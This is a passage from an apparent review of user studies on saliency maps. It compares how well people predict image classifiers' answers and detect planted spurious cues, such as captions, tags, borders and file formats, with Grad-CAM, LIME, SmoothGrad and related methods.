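People who saw the maps predicted the network's answer correctly 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those who didn't. The difference is less than one photograph in 14, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.045). Showing people the network's scores made no significant difference, whether or not they also saw the maps.

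Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right on only six of the 14 photographs. As a result, they predicted its correctness well on the photographs it got right, but less than half the time on the others.

The table divides participants' accuracy by what the network did. Alqaraawi and colleagues report averages for all participants. Their conclusion also gives separate figures for the network's errors, and these figures seem to cover only the participants who saw maps. The table's other figures are calculated from these, assuming that reading is right.

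| What the network did | Photographs | Correct predictions without maps | Correct predictions with maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the animal | 6 | 79% | 80% |
| Reported an animal that wasn't there | 4 | 45% | 49% |
| Missed the animal | 4 | 30% | 44% |

By this measure, the maps helped mainly with animals the network had missed. Accuracy on the network's successes stayed the same, so the maps didn't simply make people more sceptical. Four photographs is a very small sample, though, and the researchers warn that their design doesn't support firm conclusions about each type of outcome.

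The pattern agrees with the wider literature. According to the review *How explainable AI affects human performance*, in tasks about the AI rather than the picture, maps tend to help more when the AI is wrong. One proposed reason is that people assume pictures they find easy are also easy for the classifier, and a map can correct this assumption.

### Parts of the animal and properties of the picture

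The lists of features changed much more than the predictions did. Many participants misread the question about ignored features, so Alqaraawi and colleagues analysed only the features that people thought the network used. They sorted these into things on or near the animal that a map could highlight (such as ears, legs, fur, the outline or a saddle) and general attributes (such as colour, contrast, blur, lighting and background).

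On average, 83.9% of the features a participant named with maps belonged to the first group, compared with 54.6% without maps. For horses, people with maps mentioned the legs, tail, belly and outline more often, and colour and the background less often, than people without maps.

Saliency maps draw people's attention to particular parts of a picture. This is useful if the classifier relies on those parts, but a property of the whole picture, such as its brightness, may matter too. Suppose a classifier misses a black cat because the photograph is too dark. A map can mark the cat's ears, but it can't mark darkness, which isn't in any one place. Someone who has studied several maps may look for ears in the next photograph and not think about the light.

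The figures are weaker evidence that maps make people *overlook* general properties. They are shares, so when a participant names more body parts, the share of general properties falls even if the participant mentions just as many of them. The general category also included trees and other background objects, so part of the shift was from the animal's surroundings to the animal itself, both of which a map can highlight.

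Nobody knew which features this network used, so the researchers couldn't mark the lists as right or wrong. Noticing a feature also doesn't tell people how much it matters. A participant who learns that the network responds to a cat's nose still can't say how far the score will fall if the nose is hidden, or whether the ears will make up for it. This may be why people's predictions improved so little even though what they noticed changed a lot. *Understanding the Role of Explanations in Computer Vision Applications* (Alqaraawi, 2022), a thesis reporting four user studies, also concludes that saliency maps improve prediction only moderately.

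### Three kinds of map compared

Other methods might have served people better than layer-wise relevance propagation. A 2025 experiment with 166 participants compared three of them. Grad-CAM produces coarse blobs, and LIME highlights whole patches of the photograph. Guided Backpropagation traces the score back to the pixels but keeps only positive contributions along the way, which usually produces something like a drawing of edges.

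The participants were graduates in information or communication technology, and about half had never used a saliency map. Each person used one method and saw 12 ImageNet categories. For each category, they studied three photographs with their maps, estimated what percentage of such photographs the classifier would get right, and predicted which of six more photographs it would label correctly. At the end, they rated their satisfaction and trust.

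The researchers also computed seven metrics for the maps. The table includes three of them: deletion, insertion, and the share of each map's highlighting that falls inside a box around the object.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation (1 to 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the maps (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Trust in the classifier (1 to 5) | 3.22 | 3.19 | 3.27 |
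| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong answers about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Highlighting inside the box (higher is better) | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of the seven metrics, Grad-CAM on two and LIME on one. But people judged the classifier most accurately with Grad-CAM. They estimated its accuracy significantly more closely than either other group, and made significantly fewer mistakes about single photographs than the LIME group. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that Guided Backpropagation would do best with people, because they thought human vision favours edges.

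This is a clear case where the method with the best metrics was not the most useful, but Grad-CAM's advantage was only two or three percentage points. How the maps were displayed may have contributed to it. Grad-CAM's colours lay over a clearly visible photograph, LIME's photograph was faint, and Guided Backpropagation had no photograph behind it. All groups could see the original above the map, but only the Grad-CAM group could easily tell which part of the object a highlight covered. Baer and colleagues argue more generally that maps from different methods differ in appearance and complexity as well as correctness, so it is hard to say which difference affected people.

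None of the three groups did well in absolute terms. A smaller network of the same family labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly. If the six photographs in each trial were typical, a participant who ticked all six would have been wrong only about a quarter of the time, less often than any of the groups.

The researchers also checked whether people made closer estimates for categories whose maps had better metrics. The results were mixed:

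- Better deletion scores went with closer estimates for Guided Backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME.
- Maps that changed more when the photograph changed slightly, which is supposed to be a fault, went with closer estimates for Grad-CAM and LIME.
- More highlighting inside the box around the object went with closer estimates for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation.

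The last result suggests that people's preference for maps that stay on the object may sometimes help them judge a classifier. For Grad-CAM, people's estimates for a category were about 1.4 points closer to the truth when 10 percentage points more of the highlighting fell inside the box. Perhaps people took a map on the object as a sign of a good classifier and gave a high estimate, which was correct when the classifier was good at that category. With only 12 categories, this could also be a coincidence.

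### Checking the labels of dogs

People who use a classifier often have to decide whether to accept its answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 people without special training. About half checked labels for ImageNet photographs and half checked dog breeds. Everyone saw the photograph, the label and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of visual aid.

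One of the aids was Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the score for the label as high as possible. Another was a heatmap of the most eye-catching object, which a separate program produced without any information about the classifier.

| Visual aid | ImageNet: correct decisions | Dogs: correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
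| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Most eye-catching object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On dog images, average accuracy was lower with both heatmaps of the classifier, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, but only the drop for Extremal Perturbation was statistically significant. On ImageNet, no heatmap led to significantly higher accuracy than the one that ignored the classifier. If seeing the classifier's evidence had helped people check its answers, they should have been more accurate with a map of that evidence than with the map that ignored it.

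Nguyen and colleagues found that people who saw explanations of the classifier's answer tended to accept its label more often. The classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs in the experiment, partly because the researchers had altered some of them to fool it, so accepting its label was usually a mistake. The heatmaps usually covered a broad area of the dog's body without singling out a feature that distinguishes the breed. Someone who doesn't know the breeds can easily take such a map as confirmation of the label because it highlights the dog.

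How closely a map matched the box around the object was a poor guide to people's accuracy. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the overlap between map and box correlated weakly with accuracy (0.22). For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for Extremal Perturbation on both image sets, the correlations between accuracy and three measures of this match were close to zero. People often made the right decision with a map that missed the object, presumably because they recognised the object without the map.

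### Difficult tasks and poor maps

The main objection to all these experiments is that participants' scores depend on the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the maps. People may learn nothing from a good map if the question is too hard, and they may answer an easy question correctly even with a useless map. In pilot studies, Alqaraawi and colleagues found that the network's output was easy to predict for photographs with a high network score and almost impossible to predict for those with a score near the cutoff, so they chose photographs in between. Their figure of 60.7% depends on this choice.

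In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues gave people the same task with three pairs of categories. The 1,150 participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new ones, and repeated this twice. Some saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, so participants could not simply read the answer off a map.

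The classifier for huskies and wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The second classifier told apart two families of leaves that don't differ in overall shape. The third often confused two species of fox. For the huskies and foxes, half of the photographs were ones the classifier got wrong, so recognising the animal didn't help people predict the classifier's answer. The table gives the share of correct predictions in the last of the three tests for two of the six methods. SmoothGrad averages pixel-by-pixel gradients over several noisy copies of the photograph.

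| Categories | No map | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Across the three tests combined, both methods helped significantly with huskies and wolves, and SmoothGrad also helped with leaves. None of the six methods helped significantly with foxes. The same kind of map can therefore seem helpful or not depending on the categories.

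The maps may have failed to help with the foxes because they highlighted similar regions for both kinds of fox. If both maps mark the ears, a viewer still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to their width, their colour or something else, whereas the difference is obvious when a husky's map marks snow and a wolf's marks grass. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three pairs of categories, which differ in many other ways. Colin and colleagues considered whether the fox maps were less faithful, but the maps' deletion scores didn't explain the failure, and across the experiments more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful. How complicated the maps looked didn't explain the failure either.

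The objection is strongest against comparing different tasks, or against reading a score such as 60.7% as a measure of how good the maps are. It is weaker when people with and without maps do the same task. Colin and colleagues put each participant in only one group, and every group in the fox task saw the same foxes. Task difficulty therefore can't explain a difference between the groups, but it can hide one. The fox result shows that the maps didn't help people with that question, but it doesn't show that the maps were unfaithful.

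Success at predicting the classifier may also not carry over to real decisions. *How explainable AI affects human performance* cites researchers who call predicting an AI's answers a "proxy task" and caution that a map's benefit there may disappear when people have to classify the picture themselves. The review still considers such tasks informative for developers and safety evaluators, whose job is to find out what the AI does.

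### Asking people whether they understand

Asking participants how well they understand the classifier gives weaker evidence than a prediction task, although their answers don't depend on a particular set of fox images. In the 2025 comparison, 96% of participants agreed after two practice trials that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps, but they then got 37% to 40% of the single photographs wrong. In Alqaraawi and colleagues' study, the maps improved people's predictions slightly but didn't change their confidence.

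Baer and colleagues compared the two measures while controlling how correct the explanations were. They used wiggly line graphs instead of photographs, because people can often compensate for a poor map by recognising what a photograph shows. Their 200 participants predicted whether a simulated AI would put each graph in class A or class B. Class A graphs had an added peak and class B graphs an added valley, both hard to spot among the random ups and downs. A heatmap marked the peak or valley, and the researchers made it less correct by shifting it sideways. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more, with 50% accuracy expected from guessing.

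| Overlap between the heatmap and the true feature | Correct predictions | Agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 59% |
| 70% | 54.4% | 40% |
| 55% | 52.5% | 37% |

At 55% overlap, people's predictions were close to chance, yet more than a third of them said they understood. A fourth group, with 85% overlap, predicted 62.5% correctly, but it was unclear from the experiment whether this was a real drop from 69.0%. Across all participants, the five ratings agreed closely with one another but had correlations of at most 0.24 with prediction accuracy. Those correlations were somewhat higher, between 0.28 and 0.43, when the heatmaps were fully correct. People's sense of understanding was therefore less informative about their accuracy when the heatmaps were faulty.

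Of the 51 people shown fully correct heatmaps, 23 predicted at least 80% of the AI's answers, but only 12 of those 23 could name the peaks and valleys when asked what the AI used. Nine described some other pattern and two reported none. These 11 may have learned to link a highlighted shape with a class without being able to put it into words, and Baer and colleagues suggest think-aloud sessions to find out.

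The other 28 people predicted less accurately even though their heatmaps marked exactly the right place. Some participants in every group seem to have looked only at the colours. In all, 23 of the 200 described the highlighting but not the line beneath it, writing, for example, that the AI "focused on the hot areas".

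## Tests in which the right answer is known

Baer and colleagues could mark their participants' answers because they had chosen the feature that their simulated AI used. An ordinary image classifier learns its own cues during training, so some researchers plant a cue in the training photographs, such as a caption that always goes with one label, and check by experiment whether the classifier relies on it. They then ask people to work out the answer from saliency maps.

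### Picture or caption

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) ran an early test of this kind. They wanted to compare saliency maps with TCAV, a method the paper introduces, in a case where they knew what the network had used. TCAV measures how strongly a concept, such as stripes, affects a network's score for a label, such as "zebra". The user defines the concept with example pictures.

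The researchers took photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption on each. With 0% noise, the caption always named the object, so a network could learn to recognise the word and ignore the picture. With 30% noise, each caption had a 30% chance of being a random word, such as "rabbit", and with 100% noise every caption was random. They trained four networks, each with a different amount of caption noise.

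Noise makes captions less useful but doesn't show what a network learned, so the researchers tested each network on photographs without captions. A network that had relied on the captions should do worse on these than one that had relied on the picture. All four networks still recognised cabs. For cucumbers, accuracy rose with the amount of noise, which suggests that networks trained with reliable captions had come to depend on them.

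This check is inconclusive, because a network that can recognise a cab without a caption may still use the caption when there is one. Kim and colleagues call their answer an approximation of the truth. It is most reliable for the network trained with 100% noise, because the captions could not have helped that network classify the images.

For the human test, 50 online workers judged maps of the networks trained with 0% and 100% noise. The maps came from SmoothGrad and from Integrated Gradients, which adds up pixel gradients along a path from a blank picture to the photograph. Each worker did six tasks about one network, one for each combination of the three categories and two kinds of map. In each task, they saw four photographs with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network, and rated their own confidence.

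The workers correctly identified whether the picture or the caption was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, which is a difference of about six answers out of 300. In over half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between picture and caption or rated the wrong one higher. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right answer, the other kind did not. The workers were also very confident roughly as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

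The paper doesn't analyse which features of the maps misled people, and the workers didn't give written reasons. In its main example, the cab, people thought the caption mattered more with 0% noise, although the network could recognise cabs without it. With 100% noise, they saw no clear difference. Perhaps the lettering stood out because it has sharp edges, which gradient methods often highlight, and because a word is easier to make out than speckles on a car.

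### Highlighting a cue the network ignores

A later study supports this guess. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in X-rays and dog photographs: a small text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. To check whether a network relied on a cue, they added it to pictures that lacked it and counted how often the network switched to the label that went with the cue. They called a network faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time and normal if it switched less than 10% for every cue. This check is stricter than removing captions because it shows that the cue can override the rest of the picture.

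The researchers then compared each map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 on their measure of visual similarity means the two maps are identical. The table shows the results for SmoothGrad.

| Task | Faulty network, which uses the tag | Normal network, which ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Bone age from hand X-rays | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Arthritis from knee X-rays | 0.49 | 0.48 |
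| Dog breeds | 0.76 | 0.73 |

For knees and dogs, the maps resembled the ideal map almost equally whether or not the network used the tag. Some of this similarity may come from the large dark areas in both maps. Even so, a highlighted tag on such a map is little reason to conclude that the network depends on it. The maps also showed the blurred background poorly, although networks did rely on it. The similarity for SmoothGrad was only 0.18 to 0.30.

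Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). One of the two groups knew which false cues to look for. For faulty networks, the median rating in both groups was 4 without any explanation and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. Only people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores clearly rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2.

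The researchers conclude that the maps failed, because a rating of 3 isn't a rejection. But the maps lowered the median rating by a point, so some people may have noticed that something was wrong. A recommendation is also an imprecise measure of what people notice. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) report in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* that people in their pilot studies considered a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased.

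*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees with Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that some explanations can reveal false cues nobody suspected. But its evidence is a computed score, so it doesn't show that people would spot the cues.

### A black border around the photograph

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) report the clearest result in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. They asked people directly whether a network had used a particular cue, a black border 9 pixels wide. They trained two ImageNet networks on photographs with this border. It helped predict the label for one network, because it appeared in only 30 of the categories, but not for the other, where it appeared in every category.

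The researchers cropped the border from the test photographs to confirm the difference. The first network's score for the label fell by 31% on average, and the second network's fell by 0.3%. The right answer was therefore almost certain for the photographs that participants judged.

The 125 participants were online workers who didn't necessarily know anything about AI. They learned about the border at the start. Each saw 14 photographs, seven from each network, with one kind of explanation, and said whether the border had affected the prediction. They also rated their confidence and how clear the explanation was. Someone guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

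| Explanation | Correct answers | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 51.7% | 77.0% | 70.7% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 56.6% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| SHAP | 58.3% | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 63.7% | 70.5% | 64.9% |
| Concept relevance propagation | 80.9% | 76.1% | 64.1% |

People did no better with Integrated Gradients here than in the caption experiment, yet those who saw it were the most confident. Among the four ordinary saliency maps, Grad-CAM led to the most correct answers but the least confidence. People found the two most detailed maps the clearest, although these led to the fewest correct answers. How clear a map seems is therefore a poor guide to how much it reveals about the classifier.

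Participants' 63.7% accuracy with Grad-CAM combines very different results for the two networks. They said the border mattered 75% of the time when it did and 47% of the time when it didn't. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation usually highlighted the edges more when the border had an effect, but occasionally did so for the network that ignored it. A participant who trusted one of those misleading maps reasoned sensibly but answered incorrectly. The coarse grid may have added to the confusion, because if each Grad-CAM cell is 16 pixels wide, an outer cell includes both the border and the adjacent 7 pixels of the photograph.

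Concept relevance propagation, the researchers' own method, did much better. It makes a separate map for each of the four most important filters and shows each map with example pictures and a short label. From the examples, a viewer can see that a filter responds to dark frames, which a highlighted edge alone can't show. But a program wrote the labels and the researchers edited them where they thought it necessary, so part of the advantage may come from helpful wording.

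All five groups also knew which cue to look for, whereas someone checking a real classifier usually doesn't. The researchers acknowledge that this could have affected the results. It probably made the task easier, which makes the low scores for ordinary maps more worrying.

### A cue that people did find

Saliency maps sometimes reveal a cue to people who have been given no hint about it. Colin and colleagues didn't tell participants in the husky and wolf test that the classifier relied on the background. After five photographs, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's answer 77.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for people without maps. Another group saw maps of whatever was eye-catching in the photograph, computed without the classifier. They scored 53.3%, so the Grad-CAM group did better because of what the maps showed and not just because having a map made them look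 more carefully.

Snow or grass fills much of a photograph, so the pattern is easy to notice once several maps have marked the ground instead of the animal. The black border was thin and looked the same in every photograph, so participants had to judge small differences in brightness along the edge. SmoothGrad also helped with the huskies, though it had helped little when people judged dog-breed classifiers with planted tags. The tasks differed too, because some participants predicted a classifier's answer and others decided whether to recommend a classifier.

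The review *How explainable AI affects human performance* counts the caption experiment among the risks of saliency maps, but concludes that they are valuable for detecting bias. The husky result supports that conclusion for cues that are large, visible and in a different place from the object.

Saliency maps work less well when the true and false cues are in the same place. Sixt and colleagues designed artificial animals to test such cases. The position of the legs determines the species, but they also made colour and body shape partly predictive. A map that marks the body can't show which of these cues the network used.

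The researchers compared two more elaborate kinds of explanation, neither of them saliency maps, with a plain grid of 50 pictures sorted by the network's score. Among 240 people, the grid worked better than explanations based on concepts and about as well as pictures altered to change the network's answer. Explanations based on concepts had helped people find the black border, but they didn't help people find these overlapping cues.

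### Heatmaps of AI-image detectors

A newer study, *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues, 2026), tests the maps against a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The researchers built a detector of AI-generated photographs in online shop reviews. If a shop rejects a refund because of a fake photograph, the customer may ask for evidence, and the researchers wanted to know whether a heatmap is evidence or only looks like it.

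They accept a map as an explanation only if deleting what it highlights changes the detector's score more than deleting what a trivial map highlights. Their three trivial maps ignore the detector. One is random, one is a blob in the centre, and one follows the edges in the photograph. In the deletion test, a map had to beat the random one by enough to rule out an advantage of zero.

Of 15 saliency methods, 12 passed on 200 real photographs with a small AI edit, and eight passed on 60 fully generated images. No variant of Grad-CAM passed on either set. The test also included two maps that are not real methods, the centre and edge maps, and both failed on both sets.

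The researchers could also use the edited photographs to measure whether a map highlighted the right place, because they knew which area the editing tool had been asked to change. The first two columns of the table show the advantage over the random map in the deletion test. The last column shows the match with the edited area, where 1 is perfect.

| Map | Edited photographs | Generated photographs | Match with edited area |
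|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion (hides one patch at a time) | +0.176, passed | +0.113, passed | 0.256 |
| Region ensemble (the team's own) | +0.155, passed | +0.059, passed | 0.466 |
| Pooling decomposition (the team's own) | +0.045, passed | +0.052, passed | 0.138 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002, failed | −0.016, failed | 0.183 |
| Centre blob | +0.037, failed | −0.058, failed | 0.462 |
| Edges | +0.015, failed | −0.037, failed | 0.380 |
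| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

Maps that matched the edited area well did not reliably pass the deletion tests. The centre blob matched the edited area about as well as the best real method, because many edits are near the middle. Pooling decomposition passed both deletion tests but matched the edited area less well than the random map did. Poletti and colleagues had scored maps of such detectors by how closely the maps matched the places people clicked. A map like the centre blob could score well on that measure without containing any information about the detector.

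Passing the test is still modest evidence. On the edited photographs, the centre blob beat the random map by 0.037, with a wide margin of uncertainty, so it is unclear whether a method that beat the random map by 0.045 would also beat the blob. The researchers also replaced deleted regions only by blurring them. With an earlier version of the detector, their region-based methods had an advantage when the regions were blurred but a disadvantage when they were filled with an average colour.

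Failing a test also doesn't prove that a map is uninformative. That earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map did better than the random one. Deleting even the right region has little effect when the detector barely responds to the edits.

Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, the two methods from the 2017 caption experiment, passed on both kinds of photograph. But in the border test, people who saw Integrated Gradients did worst and people who saw Grad-CAM did better. The two tests used different networks, and Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks, while this detector uses a vision transformer. Kuturin and colleagues also didn't test their maps with people. Still, the results fit the view that a map can contain correct information that people can't read from it.

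The researchers found, without using a heatmap, that their own detector had also learned a false cue. It scored 0.9999 out of 1 on a standard measure, but the score fell to 0.7254 when they saved the generated photographs in the same file format as the real ones. The detector had mostly been telling file formats apart. Compression leaves traces all over a photograph, so a heatmap has no particular place to highlight.

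### Odd maps that are right and tidy maps that are wrong

People tend to give a map a low rating when it highlights something irrelevant, but in the border test such a map could be correct. If the network used a black border to classify an image as "goldfish", a map that marks the border is correct even though it looks absurd as an explanation, and the fault is in the network.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives a similar example. A classifier of smiling faces had learned to use a watermark, and its heatmaps marked the watermark. *ViG-Bias* (2024) looked for this kind of pattern in many photographs, using a classifier meant to judge people's hair. In pictures where the false cue conflicted with the correct label, the Grad-CAM region overlapped significantly more with the face. These maps look like bad explanations, as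 does the Debiased-CAM map that marks a man for the label "Fish", but all of them may be faithful to their networks.

A tidy map can mislead people in two ways. It may misrepresent the classifier, as the centre blob would if someone presented it as an explanation. Or it may be correct for one photograph but still falsely reassure people about the classifier. A network that relies on a hospital tag has to use something else when there is no tag, so its map of an untagged X-ray may correctly mark the bones. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise people to look at maps of pictures that contain the suspected cue, computed for the label that goes with it, but this only helps people who already suspect a cue.

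A map's appearance can't show which of these cases applies. Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2024), in *Reasoning with trees*, call it a mistake when LIME highlights a cat in pictures that networks labelled as a dishwasher, a saltshaker or a hamper. But a network could have used the cat to answer "hamper" if it had learned that cats often sit in hampers. Their own method provides better evidence, because it hides parts of the picture and records the effect on the network, and it doesn't highlight the cat. Anyone with access to the network can make the same check by covering the cat and seeing whether the answer is still "hamper".
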